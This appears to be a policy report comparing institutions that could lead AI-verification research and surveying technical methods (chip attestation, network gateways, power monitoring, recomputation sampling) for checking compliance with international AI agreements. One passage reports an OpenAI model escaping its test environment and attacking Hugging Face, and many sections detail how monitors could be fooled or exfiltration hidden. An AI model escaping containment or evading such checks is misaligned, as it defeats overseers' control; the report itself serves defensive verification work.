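A government can designate a lead institution through a minister's decision, an executive order, a statute or a line in the budget, though the quickest of these are also the easiest to undo.

| Instrument | Time needed | How it ends | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministerial decision | Days or weeks | A minister reverses it | New name and mission for the US institute, 2025 |
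| Executive order | Days or weeks, and it can bind many agencies | A president revokes it | Order to say "super intelligence", 2026 |
| Statute | Often a year or more | The legislature passes another law | Bill to put CAISI into law, 2026 |
| Budget line | Usually one annual cycle | It lapses unless legislators renew it | $10 million a year for CAISI |

CAISI's history shows how much a minister can change. The Commerce Department set it up under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, under President Trump, the department removed "safety" from the name and rewrote the mission without needing a vote in Congress. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The renamed centre would evaluate commercial systems, look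 into foreign ones and represent the United States in international discussions of AI governance.

According to Transformer, CAISI has continued to test frontier models as it did under Biden, despite its change of name, and it still has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI. But in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that Burns's replacement left after a few months, that the head of NIST is now also acting director, and that officials recently asked the staff to report informally to a White House office.

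A government might tolerate that much upheaval in most domestic work. It would be more damaging in a verification programme, because foreign engineers need to know that their counterpart will still have the job, and permission to share results, next year.

An executive order can reach several departments and take effect almost as quickly as a decision by one. An order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), carries the new term and a modification date of 30 September. An order naming a verification lead could also direct the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to cooperate with it, which a commerce secretary cannot do. However, changing a budget is harder than changing a web page, and an order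 gives the chosen agency no new money.

A law would last longer. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee unanimously approved a bill in June to put CAISI into law, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. If the bill does not pass by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, its supporters will have to start again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a new Congress with large Democratic majorities and an appetite for AI policy, but also incoming committee leaders who are lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take some of their jurisdiction. That rivalry could affect verification, because the CAISI bill went through the science committee, while the bill giving the NSA a review power went to the commerce and intelligence committees, and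 each committee may prefer an agency it oversees.

A statute would not settle everything either. The June bill would protect CAISI from abolition by a hostile administration, but a president could still choose its leaders. A law designating a verification lead would need further provisions, such as a requirement that the lead publish its test results unless they reveal an unrepaired weakness.

Budget lines provide money but arrive late. The American fiscal year begins in October, but congressional negotiators did not release their deal on NIST's 2026 budget until the following January, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its bills for 2027 on 12 November, six weeks into the year they were meant to cover. The 2026 deal also barred shifting existing funds to create or eliminate programmes without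 congressional approval. Such a rule would make it hard for a commerce secretary to fund a new verification programme quickly, but it would protect the programme once Congress had approved it.

British ministers have more freedom. AISI has no statute of its own and grew out of decisions ministers made around the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. A government with a Commons majority can also move money within a department fairly easily. A minister could therefore create Milton's team in weeks, though a successor could close it just as quickly. In either country, it makes sense to start with a ministerial decision or an executive order, commit money for several years as soon as the budget allows, and pass a law once the institution has shown it can do the work.

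### What CAISI and AISI have to spend

Published figures for the two institutes look inconsistent, mostly because they count different things.

| Amount a year | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI's appropriation in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| About $15 million | CAISI's funds this year, with half of a two-year loan |
| $20 million | What the House bill would authorise |
| $50–100 million | What the America First Policy Institute recommends |
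| $84 million, for 184 staff | The Institute for Progress's minimum |
| About $100 million | What Obernolte thinks CAISI will need |
| About £66 million ($88 million) | AISI's budget |

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI has received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, and Associated Press uses the same figure. Transformer's figure is $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which CAISI can spend over two years. The loan also explains why Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of that of Britain's AISI, while Transformer says AISI has almost six times as much as CAISI. AISI's £66 million is about $88 million at $1.34 to the pound, which is nearly nine times $10 million and just under six times $15 million. AISI also has more than three times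 CAISI's staff.

AISI's extra £120 million could widen the gap considerably. Spending it all in one year would nearly triple AISI's annual budget, while spreading it over four years would raise that budget by somewhat less than half. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) gives the sums in euros, evidently a misprint for pounds.

The proposed increases for CAISI are meant for all its work, including tests of models for cyber and biological risks. The Institute for Progress's "minimum" of $84 million, about £63 million, would only bring CAISI roughly level with what AISI already had before October. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the funding in his own bill to $100 million but withdrew it. Transformer attributes the $20 million limit to a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

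The £10 million project that Milton recommends would take about 15% of AISI's budget as it stood before the increase. The same project would cost CAISI about $13.4 million, which exceeds its annual appropriation and would use up most of its funds this year. CAISI could pay for it only by stopping nearly all its other work.

### The American candidates

AIVEC's main attraction is that the companies would be members. They own the newest hardware and employ people who know how to run it. Without them, government engineers would have to buy or borrow the hardware and find the expertise elsewhere. The Institute for Progress also expects the consortium to draw money from industry and donors. CAISI could set up part of this through a cooperative research agreement, like the one NIST has announced between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute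 staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay its outside partner, so AIVEC would need a separate channel for grants.

The companies' presence is also AIVEC's main weakness, because firms that expect to be inspected would help decide what inspectors can see. Even in good faith, they might steer research towards claims that are cheap for them to prove, because they understand their own costs better than a foreign government's fears. Having independent cryptographers and hardware engineers on the governing board would reduce this risk, as would allowing companies to advise on target claims but not veto them.

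If CAISI worked alone, it would avoid that conflict and still have voluntary testing agreements with developers. The Institute for Progress likes CAISI's position in the Commerce Department, which also houses NIST's laboratories, the government's leading semiconductor specialists and the office that enforces controls on chip exports. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a cabinet-level official and permission to place staff inside AI companies. But CAISI's own staff mostly test models, so for hardware work it would depend on colleagues in the department it has no authority over.

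Foreign governments may also find CAISI's remit off-putting. The centre is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries and help ensure American dominance of international standards. A verification standard is useful only if a rival accepts it. A Chinese official could quote the remit as evidence that CAISI's designs would favour American companies, and the centre would have trouble answering. Any mandate for verification should therefore explicitly exempt that work from these duties, or assign the work with foreign governments to another institution.

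DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that ran Project Vela, has the strongest precedent. The Institute for Progress wants it to build end-to-end prototypes that protect companies' secrets and withstand attack. DARPA has billions of dollars a year to spend, knows how to fund contractors and can arrange classified tests. It also has a senior ally in Emil Michael, the Pentagon official to whom it reports, who is one of the leaders of the new coordinating group. But DARPA usually hires programme managers for a few years and closes programmes on a similar schedule, and Vela, which lasted 37 years, was an exception. DARPA is also a military agency, and even American companies may not want it near their data centres if they have many foreign customers.

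The National Science Foundation (NSF) could pay for the underlying science. Its X-Labs programme has $1.5 billion over ten years for organisations that tackle problems too large for ordinary university laboratories, and the Institute for Progress says that verification projects could draw on it without a new appropriation. NSF publishes openly, which helps with trust abroad, but it has less experience of managing engineering deadlines and can offer little secrecy to projects that need it. Its budget may also be cut. COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) reports that a House bill would give NSF $7.0 billion, about 20% less than it has now, and that the president asked for a cut of nearly 55%. Congress rejected a similar request the year before, so the final figure may be higher.

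Intelligence agencies have the best attackers and the only realistic means of finding a hidden data centre. These strengths justify involving them, but not putting them in charge. One of the lead institution's central duties is to explain its methods to foreign engineers, and intelligence agencies need secrecy to participate. American policy is already drifting toward secrecy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy.

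The Energy Department's national laboratories probably deserve more attention than they get in the verification proposals. They have supercomputers, cleared staff and decades of experience with arms control, and specialists from the nuclear weapons laboratories helped design the Joint Verification Experiment. Transformer says that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a White House site, describes the Genesis Mission of November 2025, in which the laboratories work with 15 federal agencies, companies and universities to use AI in science. A laboratory that runs the Genesis Mission's computing jobs would have real workloads to check. The laboratories' ties to nuclear weapons would trouble some foreign partners, though Soviet officials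 worked with the weapons laboratories in 1988.

### A worked example of the choice

A simple scoring exercise can show which disagreements matter. The illustrative scores below run from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong) and are based on a rough reading of the evidence above. Another reader could reasonably change most of them by a point.

| Criterion | AIVEC, co-led by CAISI | DARPA | A national laboratory |
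|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware skill | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Security clearance | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Industry access | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Trust abroad | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Durability | 1 | 3 | 4 |

AIVEC scores 4 for hardware because its company members would supply the skill that CAISI lacks. It scores 1 for durability because it does not exist yet and the agency that would co-lead it has no statute or permanent director. The national laboratory scores 2 for trust abroad, one more than DARPA, because of its record of working with Soviet scientists.

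The combined score is the sum of each score multiplied by its weight. With equal weights of 20%, AIVEC gets 0.2 × (4 + 2 + 5 + 3 + 1) = 3.00.

| Weights for hardware, clearance, industry, trust, durability | AIVEC | DARPA | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 3.00 | 3.40 | **3.60** |
| 20%, 10%, 40%, 20%, 10% | **3.70** | 3.20 | 3.30 |
| 40%, 30%, 15%, 5%, 10% | 3.20 | **4.30** | 4.05 |

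The top-ranked institution depends on how the government weights the five criteria. A national laboratory ranks first if all five count equally, AIVEC if the government cares most about industry access (getting companies to cooperate), and DARPA if it mainly wants prototypes that can withstand a serious attack. AIVEC overtakes the laboratory once industry access counts for more than about 38% of the total, assuming the other four criteria share the rest equally.

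Changing a score can matter as much as changing the weights. If Congress wrote AIVEC into law with several years of funding, and its durability score rose from 1 to 4, it would tie with the laboratory at 3.60 under equal weights. Durability is easier to improve through legislation than the other four criteria, since no law can make DARPA a civilian agency, for example.

Adding up the scores lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, but some weaknesses cannot be offset, so a government should correct this flaw before using the totals. A tool that a rival refuses to install is useless for a treaty, however well it resists attack. If the government required a score of at least 2 for trust abroad, DARPA would drop out and the laboratory would win under the third set of weights. Someone who wants tools only for agreements between American companies could ignore that criterion.

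The Institute for Progress wants all three candidates, AIVEC, DARPA and NSF, to work in parallel, arguing that the problem is urgent enough to justify several attempts. That is reasonable so long as one of them maintains the common list of target claims. Otherwise DARPA, for example, might spend three years on a prototype for a claim that the diplomats have dropped.

### The British candidates

Milton proposes that AISI start small, by reviewing existing verification pilots and trying to fool them. It could do this without paying any outside group, and the work might produce a public paper. AISI would then ask AI developers about their priorities, give early grants, recruit a team modelled on its existing red team and alignment team, and host joint experiments with companies and other governments in 2027. Milton also wants ministers to raise verification at the United Nations and at the AI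 summit in Geneva in 2027, with the AISI team as Britain's contact point.

AISI is better prepared for this than CAISI, and the evidence for that doesn't depend on Milton's word. AISI has more money and more staff, and Transformer reports that it has closer links to the rest of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, so she can already take technical findings to the people who would approve a negotiation. American companies' safety documents for their 2026 models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

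AISI's location in Britain is partly an advantage. Reid describes a government that wants to act as an "honest broker" on AI, and Britain has less to gain from biased tools because it has few frontier developers of its own. However, Beijing may not see a close American ally as neutral. AISI also has less leverage over companies than its reputation suggests, because the developers are mostly American and it lost access to US models in 2026 for reasons outside its control.

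The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) could supply the red team. Milton argues that serious red-teaming needs the experience of a state that conducts and defends against cyber operations, and the NCSC has it. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so the objection to an American intelligence lead applies to it as well. The separation between AISI and GCHQ is already a little blurred, because AISI's interim director was formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer. That may make it easier for AISI to cooperate with other British agencies but harder to cooperate with China.

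The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious research with some independence from ministers. Milton suggests a joint fund between AISI and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Unlike AISI, ARIA is protected from abolition in its first ten years by an Act of Parliament, so it could sustain a slow line of research through a change of government. However, it has no diplomatic role, and it chooses projects more for their scientific promise than to fit a treaty's timetable.

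The natural division of work is for AISI to lead, the NCSC to test the designs by attacking them, and ARIA to share the cost of research with a low chance of success. This would not require a new organisation, but ministers would need to write down who settles disputes, especially about publication, since AISI benefits from openness and the NCSC will often have good reason to object.

### Canada, the European Union and Singapore

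CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists Canada, the European Union and Singapore among the network's founding members, so each has a body that could lead the research domestically.

Canada's AI Safety Institute is small, with a budget of C$50 million over its first five years, but it can draw on strong university research in machine learning. Canada would probably do best to lead on one technical problem and leave the full set of duties to larger countries.

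The EU AI Office has the opposite difficulty. It enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, so it can demand information that other institutes have to request, but companies will be wary of showing their regulator how someone could evade a check. The European Commission could give the research to its Joint Research Centre, which has long experience with nuclear safeguards, and leave the AI Office to say which claims the law might require.

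Singapore placed its AI safety institute in the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre already studied ways to compute on data without exposing it, which is close to what an AI inspector needs. Singapore also has working relations with both the United States and China. It would make a plausible host for shared experiments, even if it lacks the staff to direct a large programme.

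### The case for leaving government out

AIVEC does not strictly need a government. The Institute for Progress says donors could set it up on the "general manager" model, in which one leader takes responsibility for solving a problem and has money to commission whatever work it requires.

Speed is a strong argument for a private institution. A donor can commit money without waiting for Congress to pass a budget, and a donor of ordinary size in technology philanthropy could double what the field has spent so far. A private institution can also pay more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July that government struggles to recruit people who could earn far more from private companies. A president also could not dismiss a private institution's general manager or stop it from publishing.

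A private institution might also be more welcome abroad. The Institute for Progress concedes that American government involvement could reduce other countries' confidence in the technology. Private scientists have won foreign cooperation before, as the Natural Resources Defense Council did for its seismic experiments.

The Institute for Progress still favors a government-led effort, mostly for practical reasons. Rival companies may not cooperate closely unless the US government leads, and officials know better than donors which claims an international agreement would need. Government participation from the start would also increase confidence that the technology is viable. As for foreign mistrust, the institute judges that starting quickly probably matters more than international support.

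That last judgement is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because donors' main strength is speed. If speed matters most, donors should start now and government should join later. A general manager could hire engineers, rent hardware and commission the first attacks within months, while officials work on the target claims. CAISI or a national laboratory could then join through a research agreement like the one with OpenMined. The early work might not match what diplomats want, but most tools will need basic tampering and accuracy tests whatever the treaty's terms.

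A private body could not do the whole job, because it cannot speak for a country, share secret intelligence or promise that a government will accept its results. Its funders could also have conflicts of interest, particularly if their wealth comes from shares in AI companies. A donor-led project should disclose those holdings and publish its failures, as any credible foreign partner would ask it to.

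### Would an evaluation institute be overstretched?

Critics of the AISI and CAISI proposals can point out that both institutes exist to test models, while verification depends on chips, networks, sealed enclosures and cryptography. Someone skilled at finding dangerous behaviour in a chatbot may know little about any of these. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, advised the institutes to favour urgent topics that suit their existing skills and benefit from collaboration. Verification is urgent and would benefit from collaboration, but it only partly suits their skills.

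The two fields overlap. A claim that the model in use has passed agreed tests is meaningless unless the tests are good, and knowing how developers train models helps an attacker disguise training as something else. Milton wants AISI to use that knowledge while the NCSC supplies the rest. AIVEC would instead fill the gap by bringing chip designers and data-centre operators into the consortium, so that CAISI's staff would not have to become hardware engineers.

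A separate budget line would address the objection's concern about money, because the verification team would not need to take funds from model testing, and £10 million is a tolerable addition for an institute of AISI's size. Management attention is harder to protect. When an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident was immediately used in Congress to argue for more model testing. In the next such emergency, a director will want to borrow the best engineers from any team whose work is not due for a year. The verification team would need its own manager and an agreed limit on lending its staff to other teams.

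These safeguards look achievable at AISI. The objection is much stronger at CAISI, because it has no permanent director to defend a new team and already has more duties than its budget can support. If the United States wants CAISI to co-lead AIVEC, it should first appoint a permanent director and secure separate funding. Until then, a national laboratory or a donor-funded manager could begin the engineering, with CAISI advising on the models.

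## The technical problems and how far each has been solved

The lead institution will start with methods that work fairly well when operators are honest and much less well when they cheat. In 2026 several teams moved from describing these methods to measuring how well they work, and some results were discouraging.

### Four questions and six layers

Much of the 2026 work builds on a framework that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. A verifier would have four questions about them:

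- Did the prover produce its declared models and outputs in the way it claims?
- Do those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties the agreement requires?
- Do the declared jobs account for everything that known data centres did?
- Is anyone hiding a data centre, or a scattered collection of chips, large enough to break the rules?

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence. Each could verify compliance by itself if fully built, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

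| Layer | How it works | What the prover must accept | Main unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip mechanisms | The chip signs a record of its own activity | Chips with approved security features, perhaps new ones | Rivals distrust each other's chips |
| Network taps | Devices fingerprint the data on the cables | A tap on every outside cable, and long storage of data | Messages hidden in ordinary traffic |
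| Physical sensors with recomputation | Meters estimate total activity, and re-runs check declared jobs | Meters, detailed job records and a place for re-runs | Hidden work that looks like declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Protection for people who report | Loyal or frightened staff |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Access to staff | Staff who lie well |
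| National intelligence | Agencies watch from outside | Nothing | Findings that other countries cannot check |

The three layers that rely on people could begin with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

### Functions built into the chip

On-chip verification starts when the chip powers up and "secure boot" allows only software with an approved digital signature to load. Confidential computing then keeps the running job in protected memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a report on the code it is running, and the verifier checks the signature. For a treaty, the chip would also log traces of its work for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues think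 the on-chip layer could eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

Manufacturers already sell some of these features, because ordinary customers want protection from hackers. Nvidia's H100 has confidential computing on the AI chip itself. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using it to enforce rules on AI still requires research. It also reports that the feature does not yet work across several chips, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. That claim may be out of date, because it relies on an older source, which also said Nvidia had suggested supporting several chips in its next generation.

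A verifier can also know which code is running without knowing what the code does. A prover can write a program whose purpose is hard to recognise, and Baker and colleagues list identifying the purpose of such programs as an open problem.

A simpler approach uses the readings that chips already produce, such as their power draw. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses these readings to separate training from inference and other work without slowing the chip, and tests the method against operators who try to deceive it. But the readings pass through hardware and software that the prover controls, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) points out that tamper-resistant ways to collect them do not exist yet. Cloud companies will probably be able to use the method to monitor their customers well before governments can use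 it to check each other.

### Why rivals may never trust the same chips

When two sides share a chip, the verifier worries that the chip will report honest work while doing something else, and the prover worries that it contains a hidden function that leaks model weights. Whichever country designs or makes the chip could build in either fault.

Inspecting a chip may not reveal whether it has been sabotaged. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) working paper by Cankaya, describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no circuits and left the layout alone, so the change would be very hard to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could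 trust and, by Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The British-Norwegian instrument only checked a ratio of plutonium isotopes, whereas an AI chip has tens of billions of transistors and runs whatever program its owner loads.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a recent survey of ways to check how a chip was designed and made. The survey found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable state. Some possible flaws are physical, so a software update could not repair them.

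Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They want engineers to develop open designs for the security parts of a chip, and methods for comparing a scan of the finished chip with its published design. This might work for a small component, but doing it for a whole AI chip and then persuading manufacturers to adopt the result would be much harder.

A compromise is to put a small secure processor beside each existing AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that one version could be ready in under two years. This approach reduces the amount of hardware that both sides must trust, but they still have to trust some.

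Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop looking for a processor both sides can trust. Each government would trust only its own computers, and both would inspect the simple optical parts that connect them. One such part is a splitter, made by fusing glass fibres so that the light in one divides between two. It contains no logic that anyone could secretly subvert, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

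### Tapping the data links

The gateway that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose would stand between an AI cluster and the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. Every data cable into or out of the cluster passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that could carry a hidden message. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little as possible.
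3. It computes a hash of the contents, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal them.
4. Only the hashes go to the verifier. A splitter on that cable gives the prover an identical copy, so the prover can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
5. The prover stores the original data. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover has to produce matching data inside a secure facility.

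The second step needs random numbers, and whoever chose them could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

The gateway makes it hard to move a secret job's results off-site, but a government could still covertly train a model and use it on the same site. Taps on the cables between chips would help with this, but those cables carry far more data than the gateway does, and engineers do not yet know whether passive splitters will work reliably at such speeds. Amodo is among the groups working on tap design.

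Some information would still leak through the gateway. When a verifier re-runs a model's answer, rounding can make the result differ slightly from the original. The verifier has to allow these small differences, and a cheat could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could then leak 40 megabits per second. At that rate, a cheat could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days, assuming the cluster is fully busy and the cheat controls every answer. A cheat could also send data by faking hardware failures, but only about a kilobit a day.

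The design also assumes that data has no other way out of the building, such as through radio signals or the power supply. Cankaya argues in a later working paper that holding these channels below about a kilobit per second is much more realistic than closing them. Leaking a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about 250 years, but a short, valuable answer could leak in seconds.

Nobody had tested the complete gateway when its designers published the design in June 2026. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits. Other engineers have built devices that clean packet headers at that speed, so the parts look feasible, but no team has shown that they work together under attack.

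Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder use of the network, limiting its speed. A group of perhaps 128 chips would have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow link could carry text answers but not the huge updates that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the wiring but not the code. The main threat to this idea is progress in distributed training, because developers are learning to train models across sites that communicate less often.

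### Power meters and other sensors

A meter on the power cable avoids the problem of untrusted chips because it doesn't rely on data from the chip. It can show how heavily the hardware is being used and sometimes what kind of work it is doing.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. It used a current probe on one Nvidia H200 to record 930 five-second traces, at ten million readings a second, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the moment when the software updates the model's weights. The paper also tests four ways of disguising training as inference, using 680 more traces. A detector prepared for disguised training, but not for the particular disguise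 being tested, caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four. It caught a smaller share for the fourth, which matters most because a developer trying to cheat needs only one disguise that works.

A single power meter for a whole building would be a smaller installation than one probe per chip, but it gives weaker evidence because it records only the rise and fall of total power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested five loads that involved no training but had a similar rhythm, including requests sent to a model at regular intervals, and all five scored as training. Training in which the chips do not work in step scored only 0.59 and 0.47 on two of the three detection rules, below the 1.00 that the regular requests scored. A building-level meter could therefore flag an honest operator and miss one who is hiding training.

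Kimpson and colleagues asked how much computation a cheater could hide even if a power meter were perfect. Different operations use different amounts of energy. On an Nvidia A100, the most energy-intensive kind they measured used about 25 times as much as the least intensive, so the same energy reading could correspond to very different amounts of computation.

Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared job uses. Hidden work has to use no more energy than the verifier would accept as part of the declared job, and it has to fit into the time that job leaves free. With the values from the A100, and with hidden work expressed as a multiple of the machine's declared capacity, this gives:

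hidden work ≤ the smaller of 2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h)

The energy limit on hidden work rises with h, because more honest work can mask more energy use, while the time limit falls, because honest work leaves less machine time free. The two limits are equal at h = 0.42, where hidden work could reach 1.16 times the declared capacity. This ratio can exceed 1 because some operations run twice as fast as the declared kind.

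That figure is an upper bound that assumes every uncertainty favours the cheat at once. A schedule the researchers actually constructed hid at least 0.41. If the verifier can also re-run the declared work under the conditions it observed, and the prover accepts several other restrictions, the upper bound falls to about 0.06. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that would still be the work of 6,000 chips. The measurements come from individual chips of an older model, so the numbers for a modern data centre could be quite different.

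Power readings are therefore most useful for testing a specific declaration. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compared declared jobs with the current a chip draws.

### Re-running a random sample

In recomputation, the prover divides its work into segments, such as one training step or one batch of answers, and records the inputs, model and settings for each. It sends the verifier hashes of these records before learning which ones the verifier will check. The verifier then chooses some at random, and trusted equipment repeats the work. A mismatch means the record was false or something broke.

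Suppose the prover has misdeclared a fraction f of its segments and the verifier checks n of them. A perfect check of one random segment misses the cheating with probability 1 − f, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 1% and n is 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The size of the data centre does not appear in the formula, so a large site needs no more checks than a small one for the same f. Size does affect how large an f a government can tolerate, since 1% of the work at a site with 100,000 chips is the work of 1,000 chips.

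Real checks will miss some false segments. If each check detects a false segment with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − fd)^n.

| Misdeclared share, f | Segments checked, n | Chance of recognising a false segment, d | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 100% | 95% |
| 1% | 300 | 50% | 78% |
| 1% | 300 | 10% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 100% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100% | 95% |

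More samples can make up for a check that misses at random. If a check catches the cheating it examines only half the time (d = 50%), about 600 checks restore the 95% chance of detection. But if one kind of cheating always passes, its d is zero and no number of samples will find it. Baker and colleagues therefore want researchers to develop tests for code and data designed to fool partial re-runs.

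False alarms are just as damaging. If 1% of honest segments fail the check because of technical faults, an honest prover has a 95% chance of at least one failure in 300 segments. A cheat who misdeclares 1% of its work has the same chance of being caught, so a single failure would not show whether the prover had cheated. Cankaya wants governments to agree in advance how they would investigate a failed check, because a cheat could otherwise blame every failure on a fault.

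Sampling also covers only the chips that the prover has declared. Suppose 1.5% of a country's computing is undeclared, and checks have limited misdeclared work on the rest to 1%. Up to 0.015 + 0.985 × 0.01, or about 2.5%, of the country's computing could then be breaking the rules. Further sampling could bring this down towards 1.5% but no lower, and it cannot catch a cheat who uses only undeclared chips.

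Until recently, checks of AI work seemed certain to be imprecise. Computers round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and AI software changes the order to save time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses statistics to estimate how much an honest answer can vary and treats anything outside that range as suspicious. This reduces the amount of hidden information that answers can carry, but does not eliminate it.

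*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of the variation is not random. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when the chip type, software, model format, division of work among chips, and number of requests processed together stayed the same. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, so the prover needs to log just one extra number for each step. The exceptions came from certain routines for compressed models, which add numbers in an unpredictable order.

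Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that exactly reproduced the results of four types of Nvidia chip. A verifier may therefore not need the same hardware as the prover. Exact matching would eliminate most of the 40-megabit leak through the network gateway, and rounding errors would become evidence of which hardware and software the prover had used. So far the program is a slow proof of concept. Its one complete run used a small model, and the experiments cover inference but not training.

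### Accounting for the rest of the machine's time

A successful re-run shows that a declared job happened, but the same chips could also have done undeclared work. The verifier therefore has to compare the declared work with the most that the hardware could have done.

Cloud companies' records offer a simple starting point. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that auditors use allocation logs, bills and usage data to calculate each customer's total:

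computing = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

A thousand chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 30 days, would perform about 10^24 operations. A hundred thousand would reach 10^26, the level above which a US executive order once required developers to report a model. Customers could split a job among several cloud companies, so the companies would have to share information to detect this. Audits of cloud companies' records are useful against a customer who breaks the rules, but a government that controls the cloud company could falsify the records.

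Memory checks rely less on the operator's honesty. The verifier fills all of a machine's memory with random data, then asks for pieces of it back at short notice. If the machine returns them quickly enough, it had no room for a hidden model at that moment. Cankaya estimates in a working paper that clearing the fast memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and that clearing the attached storage drives would take hours. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing test over a network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

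### A data centre both sides can trust

Whoever carries out the re-runs needs the prover's weights and customer data. The prover will not send these to a rival, and the verifier will not accept results from the prover's own machines.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a data centre that both governments have verified. Simple, narrow-purpose devices at other sites would collect evidence, and the data centre would check it confidentially. Scher and Thiergart, writing for MIRI, had earlier called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

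Cankaya's design, also from MIRI, tries to provide such a place without a shared computer. A sealed room inside the prover's data centre holds at least three small clusters. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. Splitters send the same evidence to every cluster, and each repeats the work separately. A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree, and both governments receive identical copies. Otherwise, the governments learn only that the clusters disagreed, and an investigation begins.

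Even a government that trusts its own cluster may worry about the fast AI chips inside it, which are too complex to secure fully. Cankaya therefore separates the heavy computation from the decision about whether the answers match. A small, simple computer sends the inputs to the fast chips but withholds the prover's claimed answer, so the chips cannot fake a match.

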